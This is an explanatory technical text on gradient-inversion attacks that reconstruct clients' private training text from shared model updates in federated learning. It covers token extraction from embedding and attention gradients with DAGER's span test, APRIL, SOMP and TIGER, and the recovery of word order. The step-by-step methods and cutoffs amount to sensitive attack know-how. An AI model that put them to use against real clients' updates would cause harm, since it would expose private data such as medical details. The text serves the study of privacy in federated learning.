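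Their GPT-2 word list had a precision of 0.21. It came from the 4,096 tokens with the largest rows and contained 875 of the 906 tokens in the text. Keeping all 4,096 candidates would give the same precision (875 divided by 4,096 is 0.214), so the least-squares step seems to have removed almost nothing. GPT-2 doesn't have the side-by-side design. Its feed-forward layer comes after attention, so the layer's input also depends on the other words. The result therefore mostly measures the size ranking, and it understates how good that ranking was, since even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of only 0.22 with 4,096 candidates and 906 true tokens.

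For short texts, the observer could in principle separate the two parts using the tied gradient alone. The row of an unused token is a weighted sum of the final vectors h_t. If the batch has fewer predictions than the hidden size (768 in the smallest GPT-2), these vectors cannot span the whole space. The observer can take the rows of many tokens that are almost certainly unused, find the directions these rows span, and remove those directions from every other row. Anything left over must come from the input part. Rounding errors would make this harder in practice because the probabilities of unused tokens are very small.

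Two common situations make the separation unnecessary. If the model has an output bias, as Google's keyboard model does despite its tied tables, the bias belongs only to the output layer, so its gradient still gives the counts. If a developer fine-tunes a tied model for classification with a new output layer, the table no longer scores tokens, so its gradient has only the input part and the rows for unused tokens are exactly zero again.

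### The perfect word list from GPT-2

It is still unclear how the FILM attack extracted a perfect word list from GPT-2 despite the tied tables. Gupta and colleagues describe the model as using a single matrix to look up inputs and score outputs, but they don't discuss the output part of its gradient.

The code that Gupta and colleagues published doesn't settle the matter. Its instructions cover the sentence search and the reordering of words, but not how to extract words from a gradient. The search starts from a prepared input file for each batch. The researchers may have computed the gradient of the lookup separately, which is easy for someone running the experiment but not for an eavesdropper who receives only the sum. Or they may have used a version of the model with two separate copies of the table.

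The uncertainty also affects the rest of FILM, because the search builds its sentences from this list. FILM's results are good evidence of what an attacker can do with an accurate word list. Against a tied model, a real eavesdropper would probably start from a list that omits some words and includes some false ones, like the one Fowl and colleagues obtained.

### Which models tie their tables

Shrikanth and colleagues list GPT-2, Google's Gemma family and the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 as having tied tables. Pythia and Mistral 7B v0.3 have separate input and output tables. Tying is standard in smaller models and those meant to run on phones, where a second table would take up much of the memory. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a hidden size of 2,048, one table has 262 million entries, about a quarter of a model with one billion weights. People are also most likely to train these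 smaller models on their own devices, so an observer of federated learning on phones should expect to see tied tables often.

There is little evidence on how well tying protects whole sentences. With updates that combined 32 short movie-review sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 5 sentences exactly from GPT-2. They recovered most or all of the 32 from Pythia, but Pythia also has the side-by-side design that their full method requires, and they had to switch off part of the method for GPT-2. Mistral 7B is a better comparison because it has separate tables but, like GPT-2, lacks the side-by-side design. They recovered 7 sentences from it at the same setting. GPT-2 and Mistral differ greatly in size, and the numbers are small, but these results suggest that tying accounts for little of the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia.

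## How attention-layer gradients reveal the input tokens

An observer can also find the input tokens from the gradients of the first attention layer. This method doesn't need the embedding table's gradient, so it works even if the client withholds that gradient or the model ties its tables. The outer-product rule G = ZᵀD applies to the layer's query, key and value matrices, which all multiply the same matrix Z. The observer also has the model and can calculate every vector that could be a row of Z.

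### One token

In the simplest case, the gradient comes from a single token with input vector z and error signal δ. Column j of the gradient is then δ_j times z. If z is (1, 3, 2) and δ is (2, −1, 0), the columns are (2, 6, 4), (−1, −3, −2) and (0, 0, 0). Every column is a multiple of z, so an observer can take any non-zero column and look for the token whose vector points in the same or the opposite direction. This identifies the token because two tokens practically never have parallel vectors in a model with hundreds of dimensions.

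This example works only with the value matrix. When a sequence has only one token, that token's attention weight on itself is 1, whatever its query and key are, so the query and key matrices get no gradient. The first token of a longer decoder sequence has a similar problem.

### The span theorem

With several tokens, each column of G is a weighted sum of the input vectors and usually matches no single token. Every column must lie in the span of the input vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. For two vectors in three-dimensional space, the span is usually a plane through the origin.

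*DAGER* proves that the columns of G have the same span as the input vectors under two conditions. The token count T must be smaller than the hidden size d, and the T error signals must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others.

One half of the proof follows from the outer-product rule. Each column of G is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so it lies in their span.

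The other half has to show that every input vector is a weighted sum of the columns of G. If the T rows of D are independent, there is a matrix R for which DR is the identity matrix. Multiplying G by R gives

GR = ZᵀDR = Zᵀ

The columns of Zᵀ are the input vectors, and the columns of GR are weighted sums of the columns of G. The observer doesn't know D and can't calculate R, but the argument only requires that R exists. (*DAGER* itself proves this half by comparing the ranks of the matrices.)

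The proof also works when T equals d, but the theorem is then useless to the observer, because d independent vectors span the whole space, so every token's vector lies in their span. When T is less than d, the rank of G also reveals the number of tokens, as long as their input vectors are independent too.

If the model adds no position information before the first attention layer, repeated words have the same input vector. For two occurrences of "the", G contains that vector multiplied by the sum of their error signals. The theorem then applies to the distinct vectors, each with its summed signal.

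### The span test

The theorem lets the observer test any candidate token by calculating its input vector and checking whether that vector lies in the span of the gradient's columns.

The observer first applies a singular value decomposition to G. This returns perpendicular unit vectors, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the columns of G extend in its direction. In exact arithmetic, directions outside the span of the columns have a singular value of zero. Rounding errors turn these zeros into tiny numbers, so the observer discards every direction whose singular value is below a cutoff. The experiments in *DAGER* used cutoffs between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, with lower ones for larger batches.

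The remaining directions form a basis U of the span, with one direction per column. Treating the candidate's vector z as a column, the observer calculates

distance(z) = length of (z − UUᵀz)

Here UUᵀz is the point in the span closest to z. A token that was in the text should have a distance of zero, apart from rounding errors, so the observer accepts any candidate whose distance is below a small threshold (10⁻⁵ for the first layer in *DAGER*).

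The theorem guarantees that the true tokens pass, but not that the others fail. *DAGER* also shows that a random vector has zero probability of lying in the span when T is smaller than d. A random unit vector is typically about √(1 − T/d) from the span. For 391 tokens and a hidden size of 768, that is 0.70, far above the threshold. Token vectors aren't random, though, and wrong tokens do sometimes pass.

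### A worked example

For example, a model with d = 3 and a vocabulary of five words might process a text that uses "cat" and "sat". Their input vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and their error signals are (2, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1). The first column of G is twice the "cat" vector plus the "sat" vector, or (2, 1, 1). The second column is (1, −1, −1) and the third is (0, 1, 1).

The second and third entries are equal in every column of the gradient. The singular values are about 2.65, 2 and 0, so the gradient has two independent directions, and its columns span the plane of all vectors whose second and third entries are equal. The observer finds the point in this plane closest to a given vector by replacing the vector's second and third entries with their average.

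| Word | Vector | Closest point in the plane | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | passes |
| sat | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | passes |
| dog | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | fails |
| ran | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | fails |
| mat | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | fails |

Only the two words from the text pass. A sixth vocabulary word with the vector (1, 1, 1) would also pass, even though it isn't in the text, because its vector is the sum of the vectors for "cat" and "sat".

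Dividing each column by its entry in the bias gradient, as Bouros and Liavas do, can remove this false entry. The bias gradient here is the sum of the two error signals, (3, 0, 1). Its second entry is zero, so the second column can't be used. Dividing the first column by 3 gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), and dividing the third by 1 gives (0, 1, 1). The line through these two points contains "cat" and "sat" but not (1, 1, 1), whose coefficients add up to two instead of one. This method requires biases in the attention layers, which GPT-2 and BERT have but the Llama models don't.

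Suppose the text also contained "dog", with the error signal (0, 0, 1). The columns become (2, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (0, 2, 1). No plane through the origin contains all three, so they span the whole space. Every distance is therefore zero, and all the words pass, including "ran" and "mat".

### Searching a real vocabulary

The observer repeats the test for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each token's vector before the first attention layer, so *DAGER* tests every token at every position. This gives a separate list of candidates for each position, and the last position with any candidates gives the length of the longest sequence. Many newer models use rotary positions instead, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Z then contains no position information, so the observer tests each token once and gets a single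 list for the whole batch.

Testing GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at one position takes about 15 billion multiplications when the hidden size is 768 and the gradient contains 391 tokens. A modern graphics processor can do this in a fraction of a second. The observer doesn't need the labels, the sentence lengths, or a language model that judges which words are plausible.

*DAGER* reports that, for a batch of 32 sequences with 391 tokens in total, the first-layer test reduced GPT-2's vocabulary to fewer than 300 possible starting tokens over a wide range of thresholds. That excludes more than 99% of the vocabulary, but most of the remaining candidates were wrong, because 32 sequences have at most 32 different starting tokens.

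Many of the wrong candidates were probably words from elsewhere in the batch. Suppose "the" is the first word of one sentence and the third word of another, and "dog" is the third word of a third sentence. Adding the vector for "dog" at position 3 to the one for "the" at position 1, then subtracting the one for "the" at position 3, gives the vector for "dog" at position 1. So "dog" passes as a first word even if no sentence starts with it. GPT-2's layer normalization complicates this calculation, but in a batch with many repeated words the span usually grows enough to include such vectors. A batch of 391 tokens could easily have 200 to 300 distinct tokens, so the test may have returned something close to the complete list of words in the batch.

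This explanation also fits *DAGER*'s finding that single sentences on BERT had exactly one candidate at each position. A single sentence has only one token at each position, so these substitutions can't occur. For larger batches, the attack removes the wrong candidates with a second test on the next attention layer, which also recovers the word order.

### Queries, keys and values

The theorem requires independent error signals. *DAGER* says that they are independent in practice and writes its formulas for the query matrix. But in a decoder, the query signals are never all independent, and the key signals fall short of the requirement in a different way.

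Both problems come from the softmax, which turns a token's attention scores into weights a_i. *Synergistic Benefits of Joint Molecule Generation and Property Prediction* (2025) gives the softmax's derivative for attention with a causal mask. As score j rises, its own weight a_j rises at the rate a_j(1 − a_j), and every other weight a_i falls at the rate a_i a_j.

**Queries.** The first token of a decoder sequence can attend only to itself, so its softmax has one entry with a weight of 1. That weight's rate of change is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so changing the token's query has no effect on the loss. Its query error signal is therefore zero, and its input vector is missing from the query gradient. Each sequence in the batch contributes one of these zero signals, which also break the independence condition. The other tokens can still pass the span test, but a first token normally fails it unless the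 model uses rotary positions and the same word occurs again later.

Yet *DAGER* recovered the exact starting tokens of all 32 GPT-2 sequences, probably because of how the software stores the weights. The attack used models from the Hugging Face library, which keeps GPT-2's query, key and value matrices side by side in one matrix. If the attack used the gradient of that whole matrix, it also had the value columns, which do contain the first token.

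The software for many newer models puts a fixed start token before every text, so the query gradient lacks only a token that the observer already knows. The tokenizer of Gemma 3, one of the models that Kalikman and colleagues attacked, adds such a token.

In an encoder, the first token attends to the whole sequence, so it does have a query signal. With a single attention head, the query signals would still be linearly dependent, because one weighted sum of them is always zero. But the weights differ between heads, so with BERT's twelve heads, normally no single weighted sum is zero in all of them.

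Adding the same amount to all of a token's attention scores doesn't change the softmax, so the gradients with respect to those scores sum to zero. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a step-by-step derivation of backpropagation in transformers, points out this cancellation and shows that it makes the gradient of the key bias zero.

To see why, let e_ij be the error signal at the score that token i gives to token j. Leaving out a constant factor, the error signal at the key of token j is

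key signal of token j = e_1j q_1 + e_2j q_2 + … + e_nj q_n

where q_i is the query of token i and n is the length of the sequence. Adding up these signals over all j multiplies each query by the sum of its own score signals, which is zero. The key error signals of a sequence therefore sum to zero, in every head. This sum is also the sequence's contribution to the gradient of the key bias, so that gradient is always zero.

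Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved the equivalent statement that the key bias has no effect on a model's output. They also replaced all the key biases of RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT, with random numbers between −5 and 5, and the model's accuracy on three classification tasks stayed the same to four decimal places. Doing the same to the value biases lowered its accuracy on movie reviews from 0.96 to 0.49, about the level of guessing. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also concludes that key biases are irrelevant in any attention head with a softmax.

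The key gradient therefore contains only differences between input vectors. Suppose "cat" and "sat" from the worked example have key signals of (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). Every column of the gradient is then a multiple of "cat" minus "sat", or (1, −1, −1). Both true words are 0.82 away from the line through this vector, so they fail the test, and "dog" and "mat" are at the same distance. The bias method also fails, because it divides by zero. The observer could test differences between pairs of tokens instead, but a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than a billion pairs. If the observer already knows one token in the sequence, such as a start token, they can add its vector to the span, and the other tokens will then pass.

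In a decoder with rotary position embeddings, the key gradient can also reveal the first token. The signals at the rotated keys still sum to zero, but backpropagation undoes a different rotation at each position before it reaches the key matrix, so the resulting signals normally no longer cancel.

The error signal at a token's value is the sum of the error signals at the attention outputs, each multiplied by the weight that its position gave to the token. In a decoder, the first token gives itself a weight of 1, and later tokens nearly always give it some weight too. The value gradient therefore contains the first token, with or without rotary positions. The value signals need not cancel, because each position's attention weights add up to one rather than zero.

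A decoder sequence of just "cat sat", with one head and no rotary positions, shows how the three matrices differ. g_cat and g_sat are the error signals at the attention outputs, a is the attention weight from "sat" to "cat", and c is the error signal at the corresponding score, including the constant factor.

| Matrix | Error signal of "cat" | Error signal of "sat" | What the columns span |
|---|---|---|---|
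| Query | 0 | c × (key of "cat" − key of "sat") | "sat" |
| Key | c × query of "sat" | −c × query of "sat" | "cat" − "sat" |
| Value | g_cat + a × g_sat | (1 − a) × g_sat | "cat" and "sat" |

The observer can put the query, key and value gradients side by side and run the test on the combined matrix, because all the columns are weighted sums of the same input vectors. In this example, the query and key gradients together would identify both words even without the value gradient, since adding "sat" to "cat" − "sat" gives "cat".

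With next-token prediction, the last token is missing from all three gradients, as it is from the embedding table's input rows. Kalikman and colleagues therefore exclude it when they score attacks on decoders.

### Other conditions on the error signals

The value signals can be independent only if the signals at the attention outputs vary enough. They may not vary enough in the last block of a decoder that classifies a text from its final position. Only the attention output at that position affects the answer, so only that output has an error signal, and within each head every value signal is a multiple of it. In earlier blocks, the other positions influence the answer through later attention layers, so their signals are normally independent. The span test avoids the problem by using the first block, unless the model has only one block.

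The choice of loss function seems to matter little. *DAGER* argues that any loss works if it depends on every input token in a non-trivial way, and tests this by replacing the usual classification loss with one that measures the size of the model's final vectors. On GPT-2, with batches of 16 movie-review sentences, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 both stayed above 0.99. Replacing the model's non-linear function with a simpler one gave the same result.

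The test can also work after several local training steps. If the input vectors stay the same across the steps, the total weight change is a multiple of Zᵀ times the sum of the error-signal matrices from all the steps, so the theorem applies to the sum. The first layer's inputs stay the same only if the client keeps the embedding table and any earlier normalization weights fixed, although *DAGER* says they always do. Otherwise the vectors shift a little at each step.

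In practice, small shifts did limited damage. When GPT-2 clients trained on 16 sentences for ten passes in mini-batches of four, the complete attack still reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.95 with a step size of 0.0001, and 0.84 with a step size five times as large. These scores also depend on the second attention layer, whose inputs change more during training.

### APRIL: calculating the inputs directly

For a single example, an observer can sometimes calculate Z without searching the vocabulary. *APRIL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this that uses the gradient of learned position embeddings. The paper mainly covers image models, where each "token" is an image patch, but the derivation is the same for text.

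Let A be the matrix of error signals at Z, with one row per token. Z affects the loss through the queries, keys and values, so the chain rule gives

A = D_Q W_Qᵀ + D_K W_Kᵀ + D_V W_Vᵀ

where D_Q, D_K and D_V hold the error signals at the queries, keys and values. The observer doesn't know these three matrices. But multiplying both sides by Zᵀ from the left turns ZᵀD_Q into the query gradient G_Q, and does the same for the keys and values:

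ZᵀA = G_Q W_Qᵀ + G_K W_Kᵀ + G_V W_Vᵀ

The observer knows all the weights and gradients on the right-hand side. If the observer also knows A, the equation is linear in Z, the only unknown.

A comes from the gradient of the position table. Row i of this gradient is the sum of the error signals at position i over all sequences, so for a single sequence it equals row i of A. If the rows of A are linearly independent, multiplying the right side by the pseudoinverse of A (a generalized inverse for matrices that aren't square) gives Zᵀ.

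A 20-token sentence in a model with hidden size 768 has 15,360 unknown entries in Z, and the formula provides 589,824 equations for them. The observer can subtract the known position vector from each row of Z and look up the result in the embedding table. Since row i belongs to position i, this recovers the words in order.

The method fails with two sequences because they share the rows of the position table. If their error signals are A and A′ and their inputs are Z and Z′, the observer sees only the sums A + A′ and ZᵀA + Z′ᵀA′, so the linear equation no longer has just one known matrix and one unknown matrix. Kalikman and colleagues therefore describe APRIL's exact recovery as limited to a batch size of one. The span test isn't limited to one sequence because it doesn't need the individual error signals.

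The formula also requires that the sum of the token and position vectors goes straight into the attention layer and reaches the rest of the model only through it. GPT-2 and BERT learn their position tables, but they apply layer normalization before the first attention layer and add that layer's input to its output. A change in a position vector then affects the loss by a second route, so the position gradient no longer equals A. The closed-form attack therefore wouldn't work on these two models without changes, although Lu and colleagues say that their attack would also work on language tasks. For image models with the same features, they use gradient matching instead, with an extra term that favors dummy inputs whose position gradient is similar to the real one.

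As a defense, Lu and colleagues recommend using fixed position embeddings or keeping the gradient of learned ones on the client's device. Either measure blocks the formula but not the span test, which doesn't use the position table's gradient.

### Leakage from a single layer or matrix

The span test shows that an attacker doesn't need the whole gradient. Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, investigated how little of it gradient matching needs. They adapted LAMP, an earlier attack that matches gradients and uses a language model to find a fluent word order. Their version compares the dummy text's gradient with the observed one for only one layer or one weight matrix, rather than for the whole model.

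Their main experiments used the base version of BERT, which has about 109 million weights. Each of its twelve blocks has 6.47% of them, and each query, key, value or attention output matrix has 0.54%. Each gradient came from one sentence in a classification task. The sentences came from CoLA, a collection of short linguistic examples, and from two sets of movie reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The table gives ROUGE-1 for different parts of the gradient.

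| Gradient used | Share of weights | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| All twelve blocks | 77.69% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| First block | 6.47% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| First query matrix | 0.54% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| First key matrix | 0.54% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| First value matrix | 0.54% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| First attention output matrix | 0.54% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
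| First feed-forward matrix | 2.15% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 2.15% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The first key matrix alone was nearly as useful as the whole gradient on the movie reviews. On CoLA it revealed most of the words but not their order, with a ROUGE-2 of 0.25 compared with 0.58 for the whole gradient.

The key matrix did so well, even though BERT has no rotary positions and individual tokens would fail the span test on its key gradient, because gradient matching tries out a complete sentence and compares the complete matrix it produces. Differences between input vectors are informative enough for that comparison, even though they don't identify any single token.

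On CoLA, the attack scored lower with the gradient of the whole first block than with that of the block's query or key matrix alone. An attacker can ignore the rest of the block's gradient, so the extra information can't itself explain the lower score. The attack evidently used the information poorly, or the difference is partly chance, since each score is an average over only ten sentences. Results from *DAGER* also suggest that the search method limited the scores. On single sentences from the same three datasets, DAGER's attack reached a ROUGE-1 of 1.00 on BERT using only the query gradients of the first two layers, which cover about 1.1% of the model.

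The most revealing layers were in the middle of the model. On CoLA, the gradient of any one block from 6 to 9 gave scores comparable to those from the whole gradient. So did the gradients of some single matrices, including the key matrices of blocks 4 and 8 and the query matrix of block 5. The reason is unclear. In these blocks, each input vector depends on the whole sentence, so the observer can't test the tokens in the vocabulary one at a time. Gradient matching avoids this problem because it adjusts all the words together.

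Li and colleagues also attacked a smaller model, TinyBERT, and found that it leaked more. Its first feed-forward matrix alone gave a ROUGE-1 of 0.98 on CoLA, compared with 0.59 for BERT's. They tested batches of at most four sentences, so their results don't establish how much a single matrix would reveal about a large update.

Each attention head has its own set of columns in the query matrix, so the matrix can be split into one slice per head. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses these slices to narrow down the vocabulary when a gradient combines many texts. A strict span test on one slice would fail for long texts, because each GPT-2 head has only 64 columns. These span at most 64 directions, so most of the true tokens would lie outside the span.

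Li and Li therefore rank the candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. They compare each candidate's query in a head with the directions in that head's gradient and average the mismatch over the informative heads. They favor candidates whose match is similar across these heads, and add a score based on the feed-forward layer's gradient. The span theorem doesn't guarantee that the true tokens will rank highest, because it applies to the input vectors, not to the queries computed from them. The ranking only has to place most of the true tokens on a short list, because later stages of the attack build sentences from the list and check them against the full gradient.

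## How gradients reveal word order

A batch with the sentences "Anna has diabetes" and "Ben has asthma" gives the same word list as one with "Anna has asthma" and "Ben has diabetes". To tell them apart, an observer needs some part of the gradient that depends on word order. How easy that part is to find depends on how the model represents positions and on which tokens can attend to which. An observer who can't find it can only guess the order by choosing the one that reads most naturally.

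### Positions added before the first layer

In GPT-2 and BERT, each input vector includes the token's position, so the span test on the first layer identifies a token and its position together. When only one token passes the test at each position, as with single sentences on BERT, the observer can read the text from left to right.

With more than one sentence, the observer still doesn't know which words belong together. If each word in the two medical sentences is one token, the test returns "Anna" and "Ben" for position 1, "has" for position 2, and "diabetes" and "asthma" for position 3. These words can form four sentences, but only two are the original ones. In general, B sentences of P tokens allow up to B^P combinations. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens, that is about 10³⁰.

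### Rotary positions

The Llama and Gemma models use rotary position embeddings, which apply position information only after the query and key matrices. The first layer's gradient therefore reveals only an unordered set of tokens for the whole batch.

Word order shows up one layer later, in the vectors that enter the second layer. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the distance between their positions, so moving a word changes the attention weights and therefore those vectors.

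Rotary positions slow the observer's search, because every token in the batch is a candidate at every position, but they don't hide the word order. *DAGER* estimates that the time to rebuild the sentences of a decoder batch grows with the fourth power of sentence length, compared with the third power when the model uses added position vectors. On the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which uses rotary positions, the attack still reached a ROUGE-2 of 1.00 with batches of 16 sentences from each of three datasets.

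### Extending a sentence one token at a time

Because of the causal mask, the vector that enters a decoder's second attention layer at position 3 depends only on the first three tokens. An observer who has guessed these three tokens can calculate the vector without knowing the rest of the sentence, and check whether it lies in the span of the second layer's gradient.

The attack in *DAGER* uses this to build sentences from left to right:

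1. The observer runs the span test on the first layer and gets a list of candidate tokens for each position (or one list for all positions, if the model uses rotary positions).
2. For each candidate first token, the observer runs the first block of the model and tests the resulting vector against the second layer's gradient. The tokens that pass are the starts of sentences.
3. The observer extends every surviving start by every candidate for the next position, runs the first block again, and keeps the extensions whose last vector passes.
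4. When no sentence can grow any further, the observer picks the B distinct sequences that fit the second layer's gradient best.

Suppose a client trains a GPT-2 text classifier on the two medical sentences. "Anna" and "Ben" both pass as first words, as do "Anna has" and "Ben has" at position 2. At position 3, the observer tests four sentences. The vector at "diabetes" after "Anna has" passes because the client's model produced exactly that vector. The vector at "diabetes" after "Ben has" fails because it contains information about Ben, which makes it slightly different. After eight tests in total, the observer knows who has which illness.

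The reduction in tests is much larger for bigger batches. According to *DAGER*, the first-layer lists typically contain between one and ten times as many tokens as there are sentences. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens, the observer extends about 32 sentence beginnings that have passed earlier tests, trying at most 320 candidates for each at every position. This takes roughly 200,000 tests, whereas testing complete combinations would take 10³⁰.

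In the experiment on GPT-2 with 32 sequences and 391 tokens, the first-layer test left fewer than 300 possible starting tokens, and the second-layer test left exactly the 32 true ones. The false candidates had probably passed the first test because their vectors were sums and differences of true input vectors. The first block is non-linear, so its output vectors no longer have this relationship.

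A decoder's causal mask would reveal word order even if the decoder had no position information. The vector at "bit" contains information about "dog" in "dog bit" but not in "bit dog", because the mask hides later words. An encoder without position information would produce the same vectors for the same words in any order, so a classifier built on it would normally have the same gradient for every order.

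Building a sentence from left to right carries mistakes forward. If the observer misses the first token, every later vector in that sentence comes out wrong and the sentence can't be recovered. Accepting a wrong first token does less damage, because its extensions normally fail.

The result also depends on the cutoff for the second test. *DAGER* accepts distances up to 10⁻³ in the second layer and up to 10⁻⁵ in the first. When Kalikman and colleagues ran the attack on the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, a more recent decoder, they had to raise the second cutoff to 0.1 because stricter values rejected true tokens. With 16-token sequences, the attack then reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.94 for one sequence and 0.86 for eight. ROUGE-L was nearly the same, so the words it found were also in the right order.

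### Why encoders are harder

In an encoder, the second-layer vector at "Anna" depends on "diabetes", so the observer can't test "Anna has" without knowing how the sentence ends. The observer has to fill every position before testing any vector, so there are again B^P combinations to try.

For encoders, *DAGER* therefore uses shortcuts. BERT's software ends each text with a special token, and the positions where this token passes the first test give the lengths of the sentences. The attack looks for the shortest sentence first and, after finding it, removes that sentence's tokens from the lists. At each position, it keeps only the B tokens closest to the span. If more than ten million combinations remain for a given length, it tries a random sample of ten million.

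This limit largely determines which sentences the attack can recover. Ten million combinations are enough to cover up to 23 uncertain positions if each has two candidates, 11 if each has four, and 7 if each has eight. With more uncertain positions, the true sentence is probably not in the sample.

The results for GPT-2 and BERT, both with a hidden size of 768, follow this pattern. CoLA sentences typically have 4 to 9 words, SST-2 sentences 4 to 13, and Rotten Tomatoes sentences 10 to 27. For CoLA sentences on GPT-2, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were both 1.00 with one, two, four and eight sentences. The table gives the other results, with ROUGE-1 first in each cell, then ROUGE-2.

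| Model and dataset | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 8 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.93 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| BERT, CoLA | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.68 / 0.49 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.60 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.11 |

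GPT-2's lower ROUGE-2 on SST-2 is an artifact of the scoring. Some of the texts are a single word, and the scoring software gives them zero because they contain no word pairs. BERT's scores aren't affected, probably because its special tokens add pairs to even the shortest text.

On BERT, the scores drop first for the longest sentences. With four Rotten Tomatoes sentences, most are longer than the 11 positions that the search can cover completely. ROUGE-1 falls along with ROUGE-2 because a wrong combination mixes words from different sentences. The lists from the first layer may still contain most of the words, so the low scores understate how many the observer knows.

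The attack's running time also grows much faster with batch size on BERT than on GPT-2. Attacking 100 batches of Rotten Tomatoes sentences on GPT-2 took 1.8 hours with one sentence per batch and 3.5 hours with eight. On BERT it took 0.1 hours with one sentence, 49 hours with four and 195 hours with eight.

An encoder with rotary positions is harder still, because the observer doesn't know any token's position. Kalikman and colleagues calculate that 32 different tokens can form two sequences of 16 in 32!/2! ways, or about 1.3 × 10³⁵. With added position vectors, the same batch would leave only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sentences. The observer doesn't have to search all 10³⁵ arrangements, because the span test works on one sequence at a time. But there are still 32!/16!, or about 10²², ordered selections for a single sequence, which is far too many to try.

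### TIGER: minimizing the distance

TIGER, an attack that Kalikman and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids this search. DAGER uses the distance between a vector and the gradient's span to accept or reject a candidate. TIGER minimizes this distance, so it can gradually improve a wrong guess instead of discarding it.

For an encoder, the attack begins with a random vector for every token in the batch. It runs these vectors through the first 15 layers of the model, scales each resulting vector to length 1, and measures how far it is from the span of that layer's query gradient. The sum of the squared distances is the forward loss:

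forward loss = sum over layers and tokens of distance(scaled vector, span of the layer's gradient)²

Without the scaling, the attack could reduce the loss just by shrinking every vector towards zero. The attack then adjusts all the input vectors together for 3,000 steps to lower the loss. The result depends heavily on the starting point, so the attack repeats this from 500 random starts and keeps the result with the lowest loss. Finally, it replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

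If the batch contains "Anna has diabetes" and "Ben has asthma", the attack can bring the forward loss to zero by recovering "Anna has diabetes" twice, because all of that sentence's vectors lie in the gradient's span. TIGER therefore adds a backward loss, which measures how far each direction of the gradient's span is from the span of the recovered vectors. Two copies of one sentence don't span the directions that come from the other sentence, so the backward loss stays high.

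In a test with four sequences of 32 tokens, removing this term lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.72 to 0.41 and ROUGE-L from 0.54 to 0.37. None of the ten attacks without it recovered four different sequences, and in three of those attacks all four reconstructions matched the same original.

The researchers tested the encoder version on EmbeddingGemma, a 300-million-weight model with rotary positions, using passages from Wikipedia and a classification task. These are the results for gradients without noise:

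| Sequences | Tokens in each | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 128 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

In longer sequences, the attack still recovers most of the words but gets much of their order wrong. From a single sequence of 128 tokens, it recovers about four-fifths of the words, but the longest run of words in the right order, allowing gaps, covers less than half of the text. With 256 tokens in total, 16 short sequences gave a much higher ROUGE-L than one long sequence. LAMP, the earlier gradient-matching attack, never exceeded a ROUGE-1 of 0.27 in these tests.

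Some of the word order that TIGER finds comes from ordinary text statistics. The attack draws its starting vectors from a separate distribution for each position, fitted to public text, because some words are more common at the start of a passage than later. Using the same distribution at every position lowered ROUGE-L from 0.54 to 0.47 in the test with four sequences.

Despite these results, TIGER is not the better attack on every encoder. For a single sentence on BERT, where the first layer reveals the positions, DAGER's search was already exact. TIGER also assumes that the observer knows the number of sequences and the length of each, which DAGER infers from the gradient.

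On decoders, TIGER uses the causal mask too. It recovers one token at a time, using only the forward loss and holding the earlier tokens of the sentence fixed. When it searches for the first token of a new sentence, it adds a penalty for similarity to the first tokens it has already found. On Gemma 3, without noise, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were both 0.99 for batches of one, two and four sequences of 16 tokens, and both 0.92 for batches of eight.

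Kalikman and colleagues used the same model, Gemma 3, to measure directly how much the causal mask helps an attacker. They ran TIGER on it as if it were an encoder, adjusting all the tokens together. With four sequences and a slightly noisy gradient, this lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.55 to 0.31.

### Guessing the order from fluency

An observer who has only a word list can use a language model to arrange the words. FILM, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, does this with beam search, which builds several sentences at once. It starts with words from the list that begin with a capital letter. At each step, it extends every partial sentence with words from the list, scores the results by their probability under the model, and keeps the best. The researchers found that keeping about 32 partial sentences gave the best balance between quality and computing time.

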